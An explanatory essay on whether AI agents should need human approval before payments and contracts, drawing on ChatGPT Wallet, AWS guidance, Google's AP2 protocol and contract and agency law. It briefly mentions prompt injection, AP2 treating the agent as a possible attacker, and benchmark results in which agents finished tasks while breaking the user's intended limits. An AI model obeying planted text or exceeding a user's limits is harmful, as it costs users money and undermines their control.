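# Human approval before AI agents act: the legal and practical case for and against

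## What a human checkpoint is and what it is meant to do

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out steps in other systems on someone's behalf. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also open the hotel's website, fill in the guest's name and pay. Most steps in a task like this matter little, because an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. The few that matter a great deal are called consequential actions, meaning steps that are costly, hard to undo or legally binding, such as a payment, a contract, a deletion or a filing.

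Many developers build their agents to stop before a consequential action and wait for a person to approve, change or reject it. This stopping point is a checkpoint, and an approval given there allows only that one action. Engineers often call this arrangement "human in the loop", but they also use the phrase for people who only watch an agent work or read its logs later. Under full automation, by contrast, the agent takes consequential actions without approval of each one.

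### One purchase, step by step

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, is a useful example because it has a checkpoint at every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets agents pay without access to the user's real card details. At launch, only US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan could use it, and only through "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which have their own browser and cloud computer.

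In the launch video, a user asks a dot named Rufus for a gift costing about $100. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the launch and the Wallet terms, gives the fullest account of what happens next. The agent suggests a set of herbs at $59.97 before tax. The user likes it, so the agent goes through the merchant's checkout and stops before payment. An approval screen then shows the merchant, the item, the total of $66.30, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring charge. The user taps Approve and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this confirmation, as *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent enters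 it on the merchant's page and reports back to the user. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

The order of these steps matters more than the face scan. Until the user approves, the agent has no card number from Wallet to pay with, so it cannot get past the checkpoint simply by failing to follow an instruction to wait. (A card that the user has left on file with the merchant would be a way round.)

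Companies that run agents inside their own operations use the same sequence in a more elaborate form. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sets out several versions. In one, the workflow pauses and issues a task token, a separate application shows a reviewer the proposed action, and the workflow resumes only when that application returns the token with an approval. In another, the system shows the user the function the agent would run and the values it would use, and the user answers yes or no. A third passes the whole proposed call to the deployer's application (the deployer is the organisation using the agent), which can change the values or reject the call. AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, and logging the reviewer's identity, the decision, and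 the times of the request and answer.

### Why the details must be exact, and why silence should mean no

A purchase can change between the time the user reads the screen and the time the payment goes through. The price may rise, or the seller may substitute another item. Someone may also have planted text on a web page to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the user approved something as loose as "buy the gift", that approval could cover all of these changes.

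A well-built checkpoint therefore saves a fixed copy of the proposal, including the payee, amount, dates and other terms, before anyone sees it. The copy is often saved with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Just before execution, the system compares the action it is about to run with the saved copy. If they differ, it stops and asks for approval again. An edit by the reviewer counts as a new proposal and needs a new copy. The Wallet terms make this a contractual rule. According to PyTorchKR, an approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and a material change before payment requires a new approval.

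Developers can also build some of an approval's exact terms into the payment method. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature it retired in March 2026, used the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each payment token to a single use, a maximum amount and an expiry time, so a charge above the maximum should fail even if the agent attempts it.

However, freezing the data protects only what the person has seen. An accurate summary can still omit a crucial term. If the agent writes the summary, it can also be wrong, because the agent will tend to repeat any mistake in its plan. It is safer to generate the summary directly from the frozen data than to use the agent's description.

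Sometimes nobody answers an approval request. AWS advises deployers to set a time limit, after which the system passes the request to a second reviewer, escalates it to management or falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is usually safer because a user can usually make a missed purchase an hour later but cannot undo a non-refundable one. Delay can still do harm, since fares rise and filing deadlines pass, so a deployer that treats silence as refusal also needs to tell someone that the action did not go ahead.

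Contract law has a similar rule that silence generally does not count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case of 1862, an uncle wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse sold to him if he heard nothing more. The nephew did not reply, and the court found no contract. Judges allow exceptions, for instance where the parties' past dealings give silence a meaning. But a deployer that treats an ignored notification as approval has very little evidence that anyone agreed. It could ask users to accept beforehand that silence will count as approval, but that would be a form of advance permission.

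### Other places to put a person

The distinction between approval and permission in advance is clearest when things go wrong. Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives a hypothetical example in the Fortune article *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counter-offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

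If the user had been asked to approve each action, the agent would have stopped before buying the flight and shown the details, giving the user a chance to notice the date. The user could also have learned about the bags or the refund terms if the summary had included them.

Advance authorisation gives an agent permission, before it starts, to take any action within stated limits. Here the limit was $5,000 and the flights were within it, so nothing stopped the booking. Limits can be more specific than a budget; Wagman, for example, suggests a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Some payment systems record the user's limits in a mandate, which is often cryptographically signed.

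Under monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. This suits slow processes, but an online booking may be complete before the person can react. Under review afterwards, a person checks what the agent has already done. This works well for mistakes that are easy to reverse, such as a misfiled email, but badly for those that are not, such as buying a nonrefundable fare.

If the person does nothing at a checkpoint, the action does not go ahead. This distinguishes a checkpoint from advance authorisation, monitoring and later review, where the action goes ahead without any further step from the person.

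AWS describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and the system lets later matching operations proceed. AWS points out that the human then exercises judgment when making the grant, not each time the agent acts. It advises deployers to limit each grant to a specific command, set of values or resource, and never to issue one that covers every future operation of a type.

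Visa and OpenAI announced a mixture of this kind for consumers in June 2026. Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and has the chatbot find and buy a pair. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants as safeguards. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reports that users would set the approval requirements themselves, along with spending caps and merchant restrictions, though the two companies did not yet know exactly what users would see.

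Visa expected that customers would at first still approve most purchases through a notification. Forestell then asked his interviewers to imagine a customer doing that a thousand times, until the agent offers to stop checking. A customer who accepts has replaced approval of each purchase with advance authorisation, probably without thinking of it as a legal decision.

Wallet, launched five months later with Visa among its partners, is stricter than that plan because it has no delegated mode yet and the user must approve every purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Some merchants refuse purchases by agents whether or not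 the user approves each one. In the week of the launch, according to Constantin, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets.

### Four legal jobs for one tap

If human approvals are likely to become less common, it matters what would be lost with them. Defenders of checkpoints say approval serves four legal functions: it shows intent, gives consent, corrects errors and helps settle who bears a loss.

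A human checkpoint can help establish intent. For example, a café owner might ask an agent to look into card readers, and the agent might prepare a twelve-month rental contract. If she reads the terms and taps to approve, that is evidence that she meant to take on the contract, not just collect quotes.

Consent is permission that makes lawful something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Suppose a hotel asks whether a guest has a medical condition that affects the choice of room, and the agent has the answer in the guest's files. The guest permits the disclosure by approving the agent's reply. Consent does not require a bargain, so it is treated separately here. A payment involves both, because the buyer intends to buy and also permits someone to take money from an account.

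The most familiar purpose of a human checkpoint is to catch errors. For example, a parent asked to approve a booking for 14 June remembers that the school holiday begins on the 21st and rejects it.

Liability becomes an issue when nobody catches the error. Suppose a bookkeeper approves a payment of £8,000 to a supplier's new bank account, but the account belongs to a fraudster. The employer, the bank and the company that supplied the agent will all check the log, which shows the bookkeeper's name and the time of the approval. At least one of them will argue that whoever approved the payment should bear the loss.

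The holiday case is harder because the user approved a budget and never saw the flights. Wagman names five parties who might bear such a loss, and she thinks no current rule decides among them. The user may have asked for the wrong thing or asked vaguely, the AI company's model may have misunderstood, a merchant's agent may have bargained the user's agent into a worse deal, a platform chose which offers to put first, and a payment company moved the money. Forestell described a similar problem to Ortutay and Sweet from the card network's side. In a dispute, Visa checks whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said things may change when both are true but "something happened in the middle", which is a fair description of flights booked for the wrong weekend.

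### Whose act is it?

All four jobs raise the older question of when one person must answer for what another has done. Lawyers use the word "principal" for the person or company an agent acts for. The legal rules developed around human agents, so it helps to start with a human travel agent and a traveller who wants to fly on the 21st.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, roughly defines actual authority as authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. A travel agent clearly told to book a flight on the 21st has no actual authority to book one on the 14th. The traveller may still have to honour that booking if she once told the airline that this agent handles all her travel, because the airline could then reasonably believe she had authorised it. This is called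 apparent authority. It must come from the principal's own words or conduct, so a stranger cannot create it just by ringing the airline and claiming to act for her.

A traveller whose human travel agent disobeys her can recover her loss from that agent. But software has no money and owes no duties, and the *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, which cannot legally be an agent. A user whose AI agent books the wrong weekend must therefore seek compensation from one of the companies involved or bear the loss.

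Attribution is the legal rule that treats an action, including a program's, as the act of a particular person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, a party may prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how effective a security procedure was. A face scan linked to a frozen order is strong evidence, and stronger than a line in a server log showing that some agent placed an order.

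Attribution establishes whose act it was, but not whether the act amounted to agreement. To decide that, courts in England and the United States look mainly at outward conduct rather than private thoughts. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), an English judge held that a person who behaves so that a reasonable observer would think he is agreeing must keep the bargain, whatever he really intended. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia man wrote out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. The main exception protects someone whose mistake the other side knew about or should have noticed.

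An airline that receives an approved order cannot tell whether the customer studied the screen or tapped it while crossing the road, and under this rule the contract generally binds the customer either way. A careless approval of a booking for the wrong weekend therefore shows intent about as well as a careful one and gives the other parties a reason to leave the loss with the customer, even though it does nothing to correct the date.

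## The case for requiring a person to complete each consequential action

If a careless tap binds a customer as firmly as a careful one, a defender of checkpoints has to explain what the tap is for. Few writers on AI agents defend a human act before every consequential action outright. The full case draws as much on contract theory and moral philosophy as on writing about AI, and it runs roughly like this:

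1. A consequential action should go ahead only if the principal wants that action on its actual terms.
2. Nobody can settle all of those terms in advance, so the principal can judge them only when the agent has a final proposal.
3. A distinct act at that moment records the decision, prompts some thought and marks the point where preparation ends and commitment begins. Little else in an automated transaction does this.
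4. Somebody has to answer for the action, and an AI agent cannot.
5. So a person who can answer for the action should see its final terms and complete it.

People who would accept an occasional bad purchase to avoid ever being interrupted will reject the first premise, and advance authorisation suits them. The other premises need closer examination.

### What a formality does

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, published the classic account of legal formalities, "Consideration and Form", in 1941. Consideration is the rule that a court will enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange. Fuller noticed that some reasons for the rule, such as the risk that witnesses will lie or that someone promised on impulse, have nothing to do with the content of the promise. He wrote that a formality such as a seal removes such objections, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's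 *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*.

*The E-Sign Act of 2000* (Hays, 2001), a critique of the US statute on electronic signatures, sets out the functions Fuller found in legal formalities. A formality supplies evidence that an agreement exists and of what it covers. It makes people pause before they commit. It also gives everyone a quick way to tell a legal commitment from mere talk, which Fuller called the channelling function.

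The café owner's agent might spend a week collecting quotes for card readers, haggling and filling in most of a rental agreement. If she has to sign the final version herself, the signed copy shows which terms she had in front of her, which a log of the agent's messages does not. Having to sign also gives her a reason to stop at the words "twelve months". As long as the supplier knows that the agent cannot sign, nothing the agent wrote while haggling commits her. The supplier also benefits from what *The Signature in Law*, a history of signatures, calls the protective function, which lets whoever receives a signed document assume that the signer gave it proper attention.

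Fuller wrote that the need for a formality depends on how far the situation already supplies the safeguards it would provide. Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, gives the example of a written guarantee between businesses. On Fuller's reasoning, courts could enforce the guarantee even if the guarantor got nothing in return, because the setting already provides the evidence and the caution.

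AI agents satisfy only part of Fuller's test. They can keep detailed logs as evidence of what happened, and a payment by itself marks a fairly clear line, but they remove prompts for caution. Someone who buys a flight by hand compares fares, types in names and watches the total change, and each step is a chance to reconsider. The buyer loses those chances when an agent does the work. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a US law firm's client alert from June 2026, states that agentic transactions "are not designed to promote deliberation". Requiring the buyer's final approval restores one chance to reconsider.

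A tap may not be enough. Fuller thought that whatever produced a good record would generally make people deliberate as well. Hays objected that this was no longer true with computers, which keep excellent records even though a mouse click is "extremely casual". One of his examples was a lawsuit against the software company RealNetworks, whose users had clicked "I Agree" during installation. The court held them to an arbitration clause, although Hays doubted that many of them knew they were making a contract. Formalities could become empty long before computers. American courts accepted a peppercorn as consideration, and the contracts scholar W. H. Page complained in 1920, in another passage from Open Casebook, that this made consideration "a form as empty as the seal".

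Defenders can answer that a weak formality should be replaced with a stronger one. Hays preferred Utah's law on digital signatures, which required a secret key and an outside authority to vouch for it, partly because the effort involved would remind people that they were doing something serious. A payment app could similarly ask the user to type in the amount or the departure date. But the extra effort only works if it is rare. A face scan that also unlocks the phone will not feel as serious as sealing a deed, and someone who types in thirty amounts a day may soon do it without reading. Fuller's cautionary function therefore favours a few memorable approvals over many light ones, which is hard to reconcile with the defenders' claim that a person should complete each consequential action.

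A mandatory formality can also defeat what people plainly want. Hays describes courts rejecting carefully drafted wills because a witness signed in the wrong place. Similarly, an agent could miss a fare that a traveller wanted because she was asleep when the approval request arrived. Defenders of the requirement accept such failures, as the law of wills does, where an unwanted commitment would be worse than a missed one. It is hard to see why they should accept them for a repeat order of printer paper.

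### What instructions leave out

Goodwin illustrates why the actual deal matters with an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every criterion the traveller set. The connection is one hour, during which she has to clear customs and recheck her bags. Goodwin suggests that she could dispute the purchase as unauthorised by arguing that any request for a ticket implies that the ticket must be usable.

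A traveller could add a minimum connection time to her agent's instructions, but the next trip could still go wrong for another reason. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but never says that their dates and destinations must match, so a useless trip could satisfy every clause. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to work, a difficulty computer scientists call the qualification problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, adds that agents make this difficulty worse because they search systematically and find whatever the instructions failed to exclude. An agent told to get the lowest fare may keep finding one-hour connections, which could be cheap because experienced travellers avoid them.

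A competent human travel agent would probably have noticed. Agency law relies on this competence when it gives agents implied authority, roughly the power to do what the job requires without being told each step. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with the engineering problem of getting an AI system to act well when its stated objective is incomplete.

Current agents tend to stop when a request lacks a goal, but often continue when it lacks a limit. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which part of the user's request was missing or unclear. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the task unfinished and no limit broken. When a limit was missing or ambiguous, agents were more likely to finish, and 77.5% of the finished runs violated the limit the user had intended. When the goal was unclear, 5.6% of finished runs did so. The test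 created these gaps on purpose, so the figures do not show how often real instructions have them, but they suggest that users cannot count on an agent to ask at the right moment.

Better models will close some of the gaps, since an agent that already warns about one-hour connections needs no rule about them. The parties can close others before the agent starts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests software that would show them a sample trip that meets all their requirements but still does not work, so they can fix the wording. Neither remedy covers facts that only the traveller knows and would not think to mention, such as a bad knee or a grudge against the airline that lost her luggage. She is more likely to remember these when she sees the itinerary.

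Contract scholarship offers a more radical reply. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) observes that judges interpret contracts by asking what a human party meant. It suggests that once agents do the contracting, judges might look for that meaning in the user's instructions to the agent, though it does not claim to have solved the problem. A defender of required approval would say that this would still leave a gap, because the traveller's instructions don't mention connection times either. If she had approved an itinerary that showed the one-hour connection, a judge could interpret that approval.

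Everything then depends on whether the screen showed the connection time. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people direct language models, makes the general point that having the final choice over an AI system's output does not by itself give a person control over the resulting action. Goodwin likewise advises payment platforms that a voice prompt or a checkbox is not enough, and that their records should establish what the consumer reviewed. It adds that having the user review and accept the merchant's terms before each purchase would reduce risk more than assuming consent whenever the main conditions are met, but would "make the product less attractive".

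### Someone who can answer for it

Nobody can fine, sue or sack an AI agent. Zerbo (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?*, concludes that someone else must be responsible for what an agent does. Under the accountability argument, whoever is responsible should accept that responsibility by approving the action before it happens.

*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, a 2026 Solicitors Journal article by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, describes what goes wrong when agents complete consequential actions themselves. An organisation can normally explain an event by pointing to the person who decided on it. This is harder when an agent acts, because the harm may come from a mixture of poor data, ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions. Where several agents work in sequence, one may treat another's mistake as fact and act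 on it irreversibly before anybody has checked the whole chain.

They propose a milder remedy than requiring a person to act every time. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior review would have legal duties and would have to define the agent's authority in advance. They also want responsibility to be divided explicitly where several parties are involved. Human review would be required at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about essential interests such as jobs, housing and healthcare.

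*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is further from the strict view than it sounds. The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, collected product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and judged how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people rise as users give up control, though they think the possible benefits also rise for some values, such as efficiency. Their assessment is reasoned, but they did not measure harm.

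They use "fully autonomous" to mean an agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. A shopping agent restricted to a few fixed tools could therefore spend money all day without approval and still fall below their top level. They propose that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable overrides and boundaries, and find ways to verify that agents stay within them. These measures would not require a person to approve each action.

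The paper's closing example supports having a person check before an irreversible action. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error because they could compare different warning systems. A shopper who sees only the agent's summary of an order has nothing to compare it with, so a good checkpoint would also link to the merchant's page.

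But someone can be held responsible for an agent's action without having approved it. Zerbo thinks existing rules on contract, negligence, product liability and agency can already assign responsibility, and the duties that Artzt and deVadoss describe arise from the decision to delegate, which a company might make only once. A firm that lets an agent place orders unsupervised, for example, can still be liable for the bad ones.

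The best reply is that paying compensation for a decision is different from justifying it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), says that people are accountable for their decisions because it makes sense to ask them for their reasons. Suppose an agent rejects someone's application to rent a flat. The letting company may owe compensation, but if no person considered the application, nobody there can say why they thought refusal was right, only how they set up the system. This reply is strong for decisions that affect other people, but very weak for something like an order of envelopes.

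Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop the action. A junior clerk who must clear 200 payments before lunch is responsible for them in name only. Critics of checkpoints suspect that they are sometimes meant to create only this nominal responsibility.

### Choices people want to make themselves

A separate argument for human approval is that people should make some choices themselves, even when an agent would choose better.

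Scanlon explains why in a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). One reason to choose for yourself is instrumental, because you are more likely to get what you want, as when you order your own dinner. Another is that the result expresses something about you. In the earlier lectures, he wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself even though she would choose better, and to furnish his own flat even though a decorator would do it better. The third reason concerns standing. Teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes may feel humiliated however good the clothes are. An AI agent that chooses better than the person would removes only the instrumental reason.

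The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar boundary in his theory of authority. His "independence condition", explained in *The Service Conception*, limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz was writing about commands, whereas an agent acts on request, but the boundary is still useful. Many people would let an agent pick their phone tariff but not their child's school.

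*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand over to agents, found that participants distinguished between how much of the work an AI system should do and who should make the consequential decisions. Their answers also reflected how much they valued taking part in an activity, separately from concerns about trust or money.

However, these choices often do not match the consequential actions. A £15 birthday present may matter far more to the user than a £900 insurance renewal. Approving an action at the end also gives the user little part in choosing it. In OpenAI's launch video, the agent proposed the herbs and the user could only approve or veto them. Scanlon wants his present to show that he remembers what his wife likes and has used his own imagination, and an approval screen cannot supply either. Someone who cares about this needs to take part earlier,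 while there are still several options to consider. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* recommends that designers let users take part in selected stages of a task as well as set approval checkpoints. Defenders can fairly say that the final veto is still worth having, since without it the user might not learn what she gave until after it arrived.

Choosing can also be a burden. Scanlon would sometimes rather let knowledgeable friends order for him in an unfamiliar restaurant, and he might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job.

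### Small, frequent and reversible actions

Even small actions, such as paying for an hour's parking or reordering coffee filters, make legally binding contracts. If a restaurant's agent placed 40 supply orders a day and the manager took 30 seconds to check each one, she would spend 20 minutes a day on approvals, much of it on goods the supplier would take back anyway. Fuller's own limit applies here, because a formality adds little where a free return already protects the buyer.

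Scanlon's account also weakens the case for a universal rule. He imagines that his gym is closing down and gives members a date by which to empty their lockers. He forgets, and the gym gives his shoes to charity. He never decided to give them up, but he thinks the gym did nothing wrong, because he had a fair chance to avoid the loss. By the same reasoning, a message saying that the coffee filters will ship tonight unless the manager objects may be enough. The defenders' case is strongest where, as Scanlon allows, the stakes are so high that only an explicit and conscious act protects a person well enough. He suggests marriage and giving away a large amount of property as possible cases.

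Supporters of the requirement can still defend it in some of the smaller cases. A manager with 40 orders to approve could approve them all in one fixed list that shows every supplier, item and price. The manager would still be approving specific actions, since nothing outside the list could go ahead. This would take less time than approving each order separately, though people do skim long lists.

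A small action may also be impossible to reverse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single request can lead to a series of further actions. An agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another that the user might have preferred anyway. The first restaurant still has the address, and the user cannot undo the disclosure. The agent could interrupt the user less by asking only when it departs from its expected path, but researchers have not settled how large a departure should require approval.

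Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways, which is a good reason not to judge an action by its price alone. This is also a problem for defenders of the requirement, because a person who approves steps one at a time may miss the combination as easily as the agent does. To catch it, the person would need to see the whole plan, including what the agent will disclose along the way, as well as the final order.

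## The case for authorising the agent in advance

A person may be better able to judge an agent's whole plan, and not just its last step, before the agent starts. Supporters of advance authorisation would still require human approval, but the person would approve the instruction given to the agent instead of the transaction.

Wagman writes that ChatGPT Wallet's approval requirement "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

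An agent that asks for approval before paying can still save people much of the effort of shopping. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for US retail banks, reports on a symposium where participants largely agreed that agents would spare people mental effort. It gives the example of an agent that reads hundreds or thousands of reviews to find the best dental floss for a family. If that agent then asked for one tap before paying, it would still have saved the family nearly all of the work.

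Wagman's argument is much stronger when the user cannot be available to approve a purchase at the right moment. A user might want a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100, or two concert tickets near the stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the tickets sell out in four minutes and the user opens the approval request after ten, the agent can no longer buy them.

Advance authorisation may also produce better decisions. Someone who sets limits once can think them through properly, and software can then apply them equally strictly to every purchase. However, the user decides without seeing the actual deal.

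Many shoppers still want to make the final click on a purchase themselves, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, told PYMNTS that consumers will have to gain confidence in AI agents by using them (*Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026).

### Older forms of standing permission

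The Consumer Bankers Association describes authorisation of an agent's payment as "prospective and conditional". The consumer sets the conditions beforehand, takes no part when the payment goes through, and may hear about it only afterwards.

Banks have long worked this way. A British customer who sets up a standing order tells her bank once to pay a fixed sum, such as her rent, to the same payee on the same day each month. Automatic bill payment also allows the amount to change. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a consumer must sign or similarly authenticate her permission for recurring payments. If the amount will vary, the biller or the bank must tell her at least ten days ahead, though they may let her choose notice only for amounts outside an agreed range. She can also stop a payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. A $90 gas bill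 can therefore be paid without notice, while a $400 one triggers a warning. This is close to what Wagman wants from agents.

Standing permission can also become outdated. Some sellers offered free trials, kept the customer's card details and started charging when the trial ended. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, reports that Mastercard began requiring these sellers to get the cardholder's approval before billing started, and to send the amount, the date and instructions for cancelling. Visa tightened its rules a year later. Both networks still allowed automatic billing but added a check at the point where the free trial ended and charges began.

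Trading firms let software buy and sell within set limits, much faster than a person could approve each trade, and regulators have relied on automatic controls instead of human approval. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. Knight Capital, a US broker, did not have adequate controls at the last point before its orders left the firm. In August 2012, a faulty software update caused its system to send more than 4 million orders into the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. A spending limit on an AI agent similarly offers little protection unless something outside the agent enforces it.

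None of these precedents quite fits AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association excludes automatic bill payment, market-making algorithms and conditional purchase orders from its definition of agentic AI because they follow preset rules. Software told to pay the electric bill on the 15th has nothing to decide, whereas an agent told to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old must work out what "best" means. The precedents establish that a payment can be made without a person involved at the time, but they offer little guidance on delegating the choice of what to buy.

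An AI agent authorised in advance resembles an investment manager who picks shares for a client under written guidelines without asking before each trade. Clients accept this partly because the manager has a legal duty to act in their interests.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol records permission

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open technical standard that lets merchants and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists American Express, Mastercard and PayPal among more than 60 supporters at launch, and describes an original design with separate intent, cart and payment mandates. The current version, 0.2, replaces that design, so many published descriptions are out of date. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind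 passkeys, which will continue developing it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much to pay, to whom and by what method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be "closed", covering one final purchase, or "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

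A closed Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed copy of the order and a hash of that copy. A closed Payment Mandate must contain the same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method, and may also include a payment date, an expiry time and information about fraud risk. Because both mandates contain the same hash, a thief who steals the Payment Mandate cannot use it for a different order.

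The open versions contain limits instead. An open Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchants and list the acceptable items and quantities. An open Payment Mandate can restrict the payees, payment methods, amount and payment dates. It can also allow repeat payments, with a cap on their number and a total budget. Both must include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.

AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The user therefore gives permission on a "trusted surface", a screen in a wallet, banking app or similar program that runs on ordinary code without a language model.

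When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the order and the payment. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both closed mandates with the user's key.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
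4. The agent gives the merchant the token and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks the mandate against the order and starts the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, since the user approves the final order anyway. Wagman makes the same point in complaining about the checkout button.

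A user who will be absent gives approval before the agent starts shopping. The agent restates its interpretation of the request and drafts the limits. Once the user approves the limits on the trusted surface, the surface signs the two open mandates and the user can leave. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment limits before issuing a token, and the merchant checks the limits on sellers and items before completing the order. Both must run these checks in ordinary code, not use a language model to judge whether a purchase is close enough to the limits.

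A merchant can require the user to come back and confirm if it doubts it can meet the user's request, perhaps because the request names no specific product.

### A mandate for the family holiday

Suppose the family in Wagman's example wants to fly out on 19 June, return on 26 June and spend no more than $5,000 in total. Under AP2's rules, the agent must buy everything on a mandate's item list in a single checkout. If the flights and the hotel come from different sellers, the simplest arrangement is a separate pair of mandates for each, with the budget divided between them. The pair for the flights might look like this:

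| What the family wants | How version 0.2 can record it |
|---|---|
| Spend at most $2,800 on flights | A maximum amount in the Payment Mandate |
| Use one of two airlines | Both airlines named in both mandates |
| Fly out on 19 June and back on 26 June | No field for travel dates; a list of acceptable flights, or a newly defined limit |
| Refundable fares with checked bags | No field; a list of acceptable fares, or a newly defined limit |
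| Stop looking on Friday evening | An expiry time in both mandates |
| Ask before buying a non-refundable fare | No field; the software must send the decision back to the family |

An open Payment Mandate can limit when the payment may happen, but those limits don't cover the travel date. The agent could pay on a permitted day for a flight on the wrong weekend, and the check would pass.

The family could get round this by approving a list of flights, each with its own product code. If the airline gives refundable fares separate codes, the list could also exclude non-refundable fares. But the agent would have to find the flights before the family signed, and by then the family would have done much of the choosing.

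The other way is to define a new limit, which AP2 allows if the developer gives it a unique name, a data format and an exact method of checking it. "Departs on 19 June" and "refundable" would both work if the airline's software recognises them. If it does not, the purchase must fail the check, and the airline can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order. Until airlines adopt the new limits, the family will therefore face the interruptions it was trying to avoid.

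An instruction to ask first is harder to express. If the airline's software recognises the refundability limit and detects that a fare breaks it, the protocol can treat that as a final refusal. The agent's own software would then have to turn the refusal into a question for the family.

These limits would have blocked the flights for the wrong weekend. They would also have stopped the airline's agent from removing the checked bags, but only because the family in this version thought to mention bags. Ruling out the hotel 40 minutes from the beach would take a distance limit in the other pair of mandates.

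The family also has to choose an expiry time. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. A search for cheap fares could take a week, during which a child might fall ill or the school might change its dates. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage active mandates, and Goodwin advises providers to ensure that any withdrawal of authority takes effect before the next transaction.

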